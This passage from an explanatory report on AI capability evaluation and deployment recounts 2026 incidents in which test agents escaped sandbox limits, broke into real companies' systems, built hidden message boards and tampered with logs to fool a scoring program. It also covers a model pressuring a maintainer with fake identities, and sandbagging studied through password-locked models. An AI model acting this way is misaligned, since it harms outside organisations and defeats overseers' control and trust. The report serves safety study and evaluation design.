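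OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that the same thing had happened with its models. The models had been told in their prompt that they had no internet access, but one exploited a basic weakness in a real website that shared the fictional target's name. Irregular had told OpenAI on 29 July, two days after Anthropic alerted Irregular.

Meta confirmed its own case the next day. A spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). A person familiar with the matter said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also changed the other company's internal systems (Mann, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). ComplexDiscovery cautions that Meta has not confirmed this or released a full incident report.

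Google's incident happened earlier, in May, but the company confirmed it only on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the Gemini model guessed passwords until it got into one company's system, and used credentials from a public repository to enter two others. Google says Gemini stopped once it determined that the companies were real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that it reportedly retrieved no information. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the relevant developers in late July, so Google may not have known about the break-ins for two months.

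It is unclear whether anyone knew that the exercises were online. Anthropic writes that neither company did, and Irregular calls the access unintentional. But a source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures for evaluations that typically had internet access. Irregular also writes that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and it plans a clearer process for agreeing on each exercise's setup with its customers. If some of Irregular's staff knew that this type of test usually ran online, that knowledge did not reach the people writing the prompts. If nobody knew, only testing the machines would have revealed the access.

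The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, gave models internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July. In 10 of them, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented online identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. AISI's view of how models would use their access was out of date. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

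### A warning that stayed with one team

During cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In the terms defined earlier, internet access was a reachable capability for these models, but a contextual one from the start for the models in the Opus 4.7 exercise.

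News reports have sometimes blurred this distinction. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction stating that the models had not escaped from anything. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, however, because Mythos 5 had to use credentials it found during its exercise before it could reach the internet.

People at OpenAI had seen a warning sign weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team observed disallowed internet access in late May. The team also saw an agent using an improvised message board that allowed communication between agents that should have been working separately. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage in an internal service, and on 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident. Staff blocked a known weakness, rebuilt the service and resumed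 the evaluations.

The leaders responsible for that response did not know that the message board existed or see the significance of the agents' communication. The outage may have looked to them like an ordinary fault in an overloaded service. The company also had not yet understood what the unintended internet access meant for containment. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board, but agents soon created another and regained internet access.

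Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, apparently without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI had records of what its agents had done but had not yet recognised them as a break-in. Its own alert came on 19 July, and it connected the two events the following day.

People in the same organisation know different things, so the set B, what a deployer believes its system can do, has to mean the beliefs of the people who make the relevant decision. In July, internet access was a hidden affordance for the people deciding whether to restart the evaluations, even though colleagues had watched an agent use it six weeks earlier.

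### Operational failures or alignment failures

The companies disagree about whether these were only operational failures, in which people set up or supervised the tests badly, or also alignment failures, in which the models were too willing to cause harm to finish a task.

Meta's statement mentions only the misconfiguration. Google does not consider Gemini's behaviour misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Irregular argues that the incident it describes reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the real website lacked common protections and most leading models could easily exploit it. The website's weakness explains how the models got in, but not why some of them continued after recognising that the company was real.

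Anthropic has changed its explanation of its incidents. In July it considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model. By the end of August it described a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems. The September assessment calls these recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. Anthropic also concedes that its claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based on what Claude wrote.

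OpenAI calls its models' actions misaligned, and also lists missing safeguards and poor escalation as causes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside examination of this incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board. The agents found a way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it, including by trying to tamper with logs, which a wrong network setting can't explain.

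Some of these agents had read the evaluation's public documentation and wrongly concluded that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI used a version without that check, so many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had an answer that would have passed.

METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff. Its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is separate and relied solely on the company's own report, so it can't settle what happened in these runs.

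The evidence so far suggests that Anthropic's incidents were failures of both operations and model behaviour. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But the connection alone did not determine what the models did. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with a similar fault, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These rates may not carry over to the real internet, but the exercise can't easily explain the gap between the models, because they all faced the same one.

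A model that stops in one run may not stop in another. When researchers replayed parts of the research prototype's run, the prototype kept attacking in most continuations, so Anthropic thinks its original decision to stop may have been lucky. Google has published much less about Gemini, and three runs that ended well are weak evidence that Gemini would reliably stop.

How a company classifies such a failure affects what it fixes. A company that sees only an operational failure will close the connection but may leave the model just as persistent. A sufficiently capable model may then get around the block, as OpenAI's did. If the company sees only an alignment failure, it may retrain the model but leave the next sandbox open.

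### Checks that would have caught each error

A check that works for one of these errors can miss another entirely:

| Error | Example | A check that could catch it | A check that could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone left a path open by mistake | Irregular's exercises | Try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox | Read the prompt or the design documents |
| The path was closed, but the system could open it | OpenAI's sandbox in July | Have the model try to get out, and monitor every run | Try to reach an outside address by ordinary means |
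| Someone knew, but the people deciding did not | OpenAI's observation in late May | Require staff to report unexpected access to whoever can stop the runs | Repair the service that failed |

Anthropic now wants evaluators to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access, unless the exercise requires it. A check from only the machine where the model starts might have missed the path Mythos 5 took, so the test also has to cover the credentials and other machines the model could find along the way. Checking company names would have been less useful, because it could have prevented the attack on the website but the other two incidents in Anthropic's July report did not depend on a shared name.

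To find network paths that a model might open, Anthropic recommends asking the model under test to look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape. People should supervise the test closely, tell the model to stop and report if it escapes, and ideally put the sandbox inside a second one. A failure to escape shows only that this model did not find a way out in those attempts. The July incident happened even though OpenAI had tested its sandbox beforehand.

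Evaluators therefore also need to monitor the runs. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from this incident. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 suggests that monitors should check network traffic as well as reasoning, because a model can't as easily explain away a connection to an outside address.

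Operators should also check that the task is possible. In two of the incidents that Anthropic described in July, the model turned to the internet after it failed to reach its simulated target. The operators didn't know that the expected route to the flag didn't work, or that the model could reach the internet. AISI found that faulty prompts in some of its runs had led the agent to believe there was no solution within the rules, though agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions. At OpenAI, the evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A false affordance can thus push a system towards a hidden one. If the shop agent can't refund a gift card in the way its managers expect, it may look for another way to get the customer the money.

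Sandbox tests won't make teams share information with each other. OpenAI is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July, the rule on restarting might have mattered most, but only if the person approving the restart had first asked other teams whether they had seen agents online.

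Before a test, two companies working together can each write down what they believe about the network and compare what they wrote. This would expose a disagreement but could miss a mistake they share. If both had written "no internet access" for Irregular's exercises, they would have agreed and been wrong. The shop's managers can avoid such a mistake in their own trial by changing the address on a dummy order in the live database and asking the test agent to look it up. If the agent reports the new address straight away, it is probably connected to the live database, and the managers should stop the trial before it issues any refunds.

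## Latent abilities and what testing can reveal

A deployer can inspect the accounts, tool code and network settings around a model, but has no similar way to look up what the model itself can do. The model's abilities come from training on a wide range of text, and each one appears only when an input calls for it. The shop agent's model can probably translate a complaint from Welsh and write a database command that changes thousands of records at once. The managers have seen neither, because customers write in English about one order at a time. The second ability matters to the shop because the lookup tool passes on whatever command the model writes.

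An ability is *latent* for a deployer if the model has it but the deployer has never seen it, often because nobody has asked for it. The model may also have received the task in an unhelpful form, had too little space to work through it, or learned in training to refuse such requests. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions an odder case, a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

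Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across representative inputs. It possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt would make it do so, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the capability itself. For translating French words, an instruction to answer like a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French dictionary isn't. A capability the model possesses is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works, so it can be hidden from the managers of a shop that deploys the model even when a customer knows how to bring it out.

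### Succeeding when it tries

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They think most testers use a simpler definition, on which a model can do a task if it reliably does it under some conditions. By that definition, a model told to answer 57 to every question can add 23 and 34, because it reliably gives the right answer, even though it does no addition. Real tests have the same problem when a model has memorised the answers. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

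The word "tried" is in quotation marks because it is not meant to imply a will inside the model. A model counts as trying to do a task if that is the best explanation of its output. A tester can check this by changing the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24 and stay the same when the tester only rephrases the question. The tester runs many versions of the task under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs where the model wasn't trying, and counts successes among the rest. The model has the ability if it reliably succeeds under any one set of conditions.

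On this account, a refusal is not evidence of inability, because safety training mostly changes how often a model tries.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge several difficulties. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input changes the task, so a tester can't check that irrelevant changes leave the output alone. If the model tries on only a few inputs, discarding the others leaves little evidence. And if training ensured that no prompt could make the model try, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, though most people would say it had lost the ability. One fix is to require that some action leading to success be practically available, which for a language model means having some real chance of producing that action.

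Their check for whether a model is trying can also miss a model that fails on purpose. Suppose a model works out each sum correctly and then adds one. Its answers change when the numbers change but not when only the wording does, so it passes the check even though every answer is wrong. A tester relying only on this check would conclude that the model can't add. The full definition avoids this mistake because "adding and then adding one" explains the answers better than "adding" does, but somebody has to think of that explanation.

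### Means of elicitation

Elicitation is the practical side of finding such abilities. In 2023, before most companies had deployed agents, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a finished model. To compare them, they estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. Testers now have six main means, and a deployer can use most of them:

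| Means | What the tester does | Can a deployer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Rewrites the instructions | Yes |
| Examples | Puts worked examples in the prompt | Yes |
| Tools and scaffolding | Adds tools, or changes the software that runs the model step by step | Yes, if it controls that software |
| More computation per answer | Lets the model write more before it has to stop | Yes, within its budget and the provider's limits |
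| Repeated attempts | Runs the task again and keeps the best result | Yes, if it can recognise the best result |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on the task | Only with the model's weights or a fine-tuning service from the provider |

Prompting is the easiest way to bring out latent abilities. Guidelines from METR (2024) list failures that a sentence or two might fix. A model with a browser may respond that language models can't use the internet. It may also do half of a task and suggest that someone else finish it, or wait for approval from a person who isn't there. Worked examples also help by showing which task the model should attempt.

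In the classic case study of tools and scaffolding, METR (2024) ran agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or answering research questions with a browser. With the same simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR puts this gain from OpenAI's further training at 26 percentage points, about as much as it gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent. When METR added better tools, better prompts and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step, the success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

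Every customer received the larger gain with the product, while the smaller one came from work closer to what a deployer might do. METR warns that it may have overestimated the larger gain because it spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model. It is also easy to make a model look worse. Two publicly available agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent did with the same model.

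METR (2026) repeated part of this comparison with newer models. It tested whether the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models would give those models a longer *time horizon* than METR's general-purpose scaffolds did. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5. The scoring program had at first rejected some of the products' correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR found this error only by reading runs in which the products did surprisingly badly.

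### More computation and more attempts

Giving a model a larger budget of *tokens*, the word fragments it reads and writes, can make a much bigger difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes tests that raised this budget step by step. In a set of short hacking exercises, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on two software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. No model could complete a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

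The number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models can succeed four times out of five on hacking tasks that would take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to 14 hours.

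AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no plateau across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

METR's results seem to conflict with this. When METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million, its preliminary estimate of the time horizon barely changed. The two groups tested different tasks, and AISI found that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that a flat result can mean either that more computation doesn't help or that the test prevents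 the model from using it. For instance, an agent that submits its first answer gains nothing from a larger budget. METR suspects that telling its agents not to give up early would have helped moderately.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If a model succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

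A system with a 5% chance of completing a task on each attempt has a 64% chance of completing it at least once in 20 attempts. AISI ran each model ten times on its long exercises, and in three of its ten runs, a version of Claude Mythos Preview solved an exercise that no model had solved before. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who stopped after three attempts would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing only failures.

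This matters to the shop because a customer who wants a free refund can start as many new conversations as the shop allows and needs to succeed only once.

### Models that hide an ability behind a password

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that no known prompt reaches, but testers rarely know what they have missed. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models with abilities they had hidden themselves. They took a capable model and trained it on two kinds of example:

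- for an ordinary prompt, the answer of a much weaker model
- for the same kind of prompt with a password before and after it, the answer of a strong model

The resulting *password-locked* model performs well with the password and badly without it. In the programming task, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code as poorly as one with 1 billion when the password was absent. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back.

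On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer carries so little information. Training on one recognisable group of problems also unlocked the ability on others, including some behind a different password. Without good demonstrations, rewarding good answers often worked too, as long as the researchers could tell good answers from bad and the model's initial visible answers were not too poor.

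Recovery was incomplete in some cases. Demonstrations from a weaker model raised the locked models' performance above the weaker model's, but not to their full ability. On a task of explaining mistakes in code, the locked model fell short of its full ability even with good demonstrations, probably because it couldn't imitate them well. The method is therefore least reliable for abilities beyond those of the people who write the demonstrations, which are often the ones testers most want to know about. It also can't reveal what a model would gain from tools.

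These were small models that had learned to imitate weakness in a fixed way. We can't infer from these results whether fine-tuning would work as well on a model that had learned to recognise tests and resist training.

### Why a test result is a lower bound

People often call the result of a capability test a lower bound. The argument has three premises:

1. A model has an ability to the extent that it succeeds under the best reasonable conditions.
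2. A test tries only some of those conditions.
3. The successes in the test are genuine.

It follows that the best result in the test can't be better than the model's best performance, and may be worse. In symbols, let *s*(*e*) be the success rate under conditions *e*, let *E* be all the reasonable conditions, and let *T* be the ones in the test. Since *T* is part of *E*,

max *s*(*e*) over *T* ≤ max *s*(*e*) over *E*

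The first premise is a definition, and people can disagree about what is reasonable. The second is nearly always true, because nobody can try every prompt. The third can be false, because the model may have memorised the answers, found a way to cheat, or been lucky. For example, three successes in ten attempts are compatible at 95% confidence with a true success rate of 9%, so an observed score isn't itself a strict lower bound on the true rate.

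The lower bound also applies only under the tester's conditions, which may be more favorable than the deployer's. A provider's score with 50 million tokens per task is not a lower bound on how well the agent will perform when the shop stops it after 20,000 tokens.

A perfect score also doesn't show how much harder a problem the model could solve. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether the way a model solves easy problems can predict how it will do on harder ones. The researchers had a judge model compare pairs of solutions from different models, using only records of correctly solved problems. This reduced the prediction error by a factor of 5.3 compared with using the scores alone. But judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer. The method was least reliable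 when a new kind of model appeared, which is when a deployer would most need it.

### No success in 50 trials

Suppose the managers try 50 times to get a test copy of the shop agent to cancel another customer's order, and it never does. If the true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The highest rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes that chance 5%:

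(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

An agent that succeeds 5.8% of the time would still fail all 50 attempts in one test out of twenty. If it ran 1,000 times a day, it would succeed about 58 times a day. The true success rate may be far lower, or zero, but 50 failures are too few to establish that.

If an agent fails every one of a large number of trials *n*, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is close to 3/*n*. A usable threshold for counting a capability as within the shop agent's reach was success at least once in a thousand attempts. To rule out a rate that high with the same confidence, the managers would need 2,995 trials without a success.

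The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the managers used five different requests, ten times each, and the wording alone determined the outcome. Then they effectively ran five trials, and the limit rises from 5.8% to 45%.

Even a correct limit holds only for the set-up that the managers tested. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what a description of the set-up should include: the model's exact version, the means of access, the settings, the tools and the computing budget. If the managers wrote all 50 requests themselves, their result covers only requests like theirs and may not hold for a customer who uses a jailbreak learned from a forum. An estimate can also go out of date when a model changes but keeps its name. AISI's result with Mythos Preview, for example, came from a later version of the same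 model.

### Deliberate underperformance

The lower-bound argument holds regardless of why a model scores below its best. The model may be *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing worse than it can. Greenblatt and colleagues worry that a company might train a model to hide abilities from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions, or that a capable model might recognise a test and hold back.

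Researchers built password-locked models to imitate the effect of sandbagging, so these models are not evidence of how often it happens. One reason METR's guidelines give for putting effort into elicitation is that somebody may have adjusted a model to fail particular test tasks. Such a model may keep most of the underlying abilities, and active elicitation makes them harder to hide.

Testers can tell from an open refusal that the score doesn't measure the model's ability, but they may mistake sandbagged work for the model's best.

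A model's performance can depend on ordinary wording in the prompt, not just on a secret password. For example, if a model did worse whenever the prompt described the work as a test, a tester who always used such prompts would underestimate it. A deployer can look for such gaps without access to the model's weights by giving it the same tasks with different stated purposes and comparing the scores, but this will find only the gaps that somebody thinks to test for.

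### Published tests of older models

Most deployers don't run tests like these and rely on published results. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined how well published evaluations reflect the models of their time. They started with 112,303 records dated between January 2022 and April 2026 and used a language model to pick out 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. They scored the best model in each paper on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150, and compared it with the best model available at the time of that paper's tests.

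The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap grew by about four points a year. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common model was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the other tests took place 180 days before publication. Under other assumptions, the median gap ranged from 3.83 to 14.84 points. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score, the median was 3.52 points.

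Readers also lack the details they need to correct for weak elicitation. Of the papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% stated in the full text whether it was on, and 2.2% did so in the abstract. Of those that tested a model able to use tools, 5.6% reported whether it had any. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A manager who reads that AI can't do some task may be reading about an old model without tools, and so underestimate the one the company has just installed.

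Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. They illustrate how the effects of weak set-ups might add up, using nine steps that lower a software benchmark score from 80.8% to 9.9%. This is poor evidence about elicitation, because they estimated six of the steps from other comparisons, and the three they took from measured scores also involve switching to an older model. They also cite METR's 2024 work as finding that elicitation matters much more than the model version, but METR described the two effects as comparable in its case study.

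### The tester's share of the result

After enough prompting, tool-building and training, a high score might reflect the tester's skill more than the model's, and in some cases it does. For example, a prompt that includes a dictionary supplies the translation, and long fine-tuning can teach a model something it never knew. METR's guidelines let testers repair a trivial failure by hand and count the run as a success, which gives a score that no existing system has achieved.

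The amount of help a model needed is one kind of evidence that helps to separate the two contributions. A single programming problem can't teach a model to program, so if fine-tuning on one problem restores good performance on thousands of others, the ability was almost certainly there already. Harding and Sharadin suggest using the amount of fine-tuning as a measure of how hard an ability is to elicit. Performance on new tasks is another kind of evidence. METR asks testers to develop their prompts and tools on one set of tasks and report results on another, so help that fits only the practice tasks doesn't raise the score.

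A tester can also give the same help to a weaker model. If the weaker model gains little, the help alone can't explain the stronger one's success. AISI similarly ran different models with the same type of scaffold and found that the ability to benefit from a large budget seemed to depend on the model, though it says it can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

A deployer may not have to separate a model's own abilities from the help it receives, since any help that comes with the system is part of what the system can do. A shop looking for unrecognised abilities in its system should also count help that a customer could provide, such as a clever prompt. Customers can't fine-tune the shop's model, so an ability that appears only after fine-tuning is a lesser concern, unless the provider offers a new version that has it.

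### When failure is evidence of inability

The more likely a test is to reveal an ability that a model has, the more strongly a failure suggests that the model lacks it. Suppose a tester thinks a model is as likely to have an ability as to lack it, and uses a method that brings out the ability nine times in ten when the model has it. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability drops from 50% to about 9%. If the method works only four times in ten, the probability drops only to 37.5%.

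Testers can estimate how often a method reveals hidden abilities by trying it on password-locked models, in which researchers have deliberately hidden a known ability. METR recommends this as a check on a testing procedure. The estimate may be too optimistic, because abilities that researchers hide may be easier to recover than those that nobody has noticed.

METR's guidelines also tell testers to work out why each run failed. "Spurious" failures, such as refusals, crashes and scoring errors, have an easy fix that would work for almost any task. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Trade-offs fall in between, where a change would help with some tasks and harm others. A tester should treat the remaining failures as limits of the model only after fixing the spurious ones and making a serious attempt to fix the rest. METR describes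 these categories as informed guesses that it has not tested in experiments.

Success should be common on easy tasks and fall as the tasks get harder. If a model fails even the easy ones, something is probably wrong with the elicitation. If it handles easy and moderate versions, visibly attempts the hard ones, and still fails them once extra tokens stop helping, inability is a much better explanation than poor elicitation. The case for inability is stronger if a second team tries to improve the result and can't.

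These conditions support claims such as "this version can't do this task with these tools and up to this much computation", but not claims about what AI in general or the next version can't do.

The managers can keep the system from cancelling orders without any such claim, by removing the cancel command from the service account. This takes far less time than running 2,995 trials and will still work when the shop installs a more capable model.

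## Abilities that are believed in but missing

The shop's managers still believe that the agent can refund orders paid for with a gift card. The belief does no harm until they rely on it, for example by promising such refunds on the website or reassigning the employee who used to make them by hand.

Deployers can also rely on a safeguard that isn't there. For example, they may think the payment service limits how much each customer can be refunded in a day when it doesn't. Like the mistake about the database tool described as running queries "safely", this one belongs to both B \ R and R \ B, because the limit they believe in is missing and the agent can therefore pay out more than they think.

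### Products that did not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argued that many AI products on the market simply didn't work, and that both their promoters and their critics tended to assume they did. They started with a public collection of more than 800 incidents and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. They sorted the failures into four families:

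| Family | Kinds of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No possible system could do the task, or the necessary data doesn't exist | Software that claims to infer "criminality" from a person's face |
| Engineering failures | Poor design, poor implementation, missing safety features | Idaho's formula for disability support, whose developers had thrown out two thirds of their records because of errors |
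| Failures after deployment | Changed conditions, attacks, uses that nobody planned for | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches |
| Communication failures | Overstated or misrepresented capabilities | ScaleFactor sold AI accounting software, but dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand |

The first three families explain why an ability is missing, and the fourth explains why somebody believes in it anyway. Many cases need both explanations. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's facial recognition product at its default setting on members of the US Congress, and it wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold to 95% or 99%. But Amazon had used 80% or 85% in its own promotional material, and at least one police customer said it hadn't known it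 needed to change the default. The product may have been more reliable at a higher threshold, which this customer wasn't using.

Raji and colleagues called the fear of losing control of a highly intelligent agent "extremely premature", but four years later OpenAI's models got out of a sandbox and broke into another company's systems. The paper's 283 incidents also can't be used to estimate how often AI products fail, since the collection leaves out products that worked and failures that nobody reported. The four families are still useful, though. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces them for general-purpose models, and warns that some failures may appear only in real use, after a model has passed its tests. A general-purpose model will attempt almost any task, so its buyer can be wrong about many more abilities than a buyer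 of facial recognition software, which has only one function to check.

### Equal scores and unequal work

Benchmark scores often lead people to believe that a model can do a job. Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, has tested how well models do the work of its own staff.

In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The score was the share of requirements met, using those Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

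In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 82% and 65% respectively, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can take over 65% of the work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out that the models may have met mostly the easier requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra designed an experiment on other models and gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

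No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Unlike a new employee, the models also had no chance to respond to feedback, so the scores may understate what they could do under supervision.

Models can tie on an index and still differ widely at work, for several reasons. A combined score can hide opposite strengths. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone. A company that chose a model for programming by overall score would have picked the weaker one. Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers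 sometimes train models for them. Epoch's models did better on well-defined work such as coding than on work that called for judgement, which is harder to turn into a benchmark.

Small differences can also grow over a long job. Suppose a job has 20 steps that all have to be right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 67% of such jobs without a mistake, and a model at 95% will finish 36%. A benchmark of single steps would put the two models three points apart. (This is about whole jobs, so it doesn't directly explain Epoch's scores, which give credit for parts of a task.)

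Another test uses paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and counts a project as automated only if human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The best agent reached 2.5% when the test first came out. The newer models still fall short on most projects, but a business that relied on the original figure would underestimate them several times over.

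Better models may also make the remaining gaps harder to see. The Decoder describes a test of 91 knowledge-work tasks in which weaker models missed files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader could catch only by combining several sources. A deployer who receives an unusable file learns within minutes that the system can't do the task, but one who receives a polished report with a missing detail may become more confident that it can.

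### A safeguard in one version of a product

In a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, seven chatbots answered questions about voting logistics before the US midterm elections of November 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 14% of the answers given in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers on elections.

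Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface, through which other companies' programs send text to the model. A provider's own chatbot may add instructions, web searches and filters that these programs lack unless their developers supply them. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface.

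If the nonprofit is right, the safeguards did little for ordinary users either. Settling the matter would require asking the same questions through both interfaces in the same week, often enough to tell a real difference from chance. Deployers have reason to worry under either account, because most of them build on the developer interface. If the shop's managers tried the provider's public chatbot, saw it send people to an official website for legal questions, and expected the same from their agent, they could be relying on a safeguard they had never installed.

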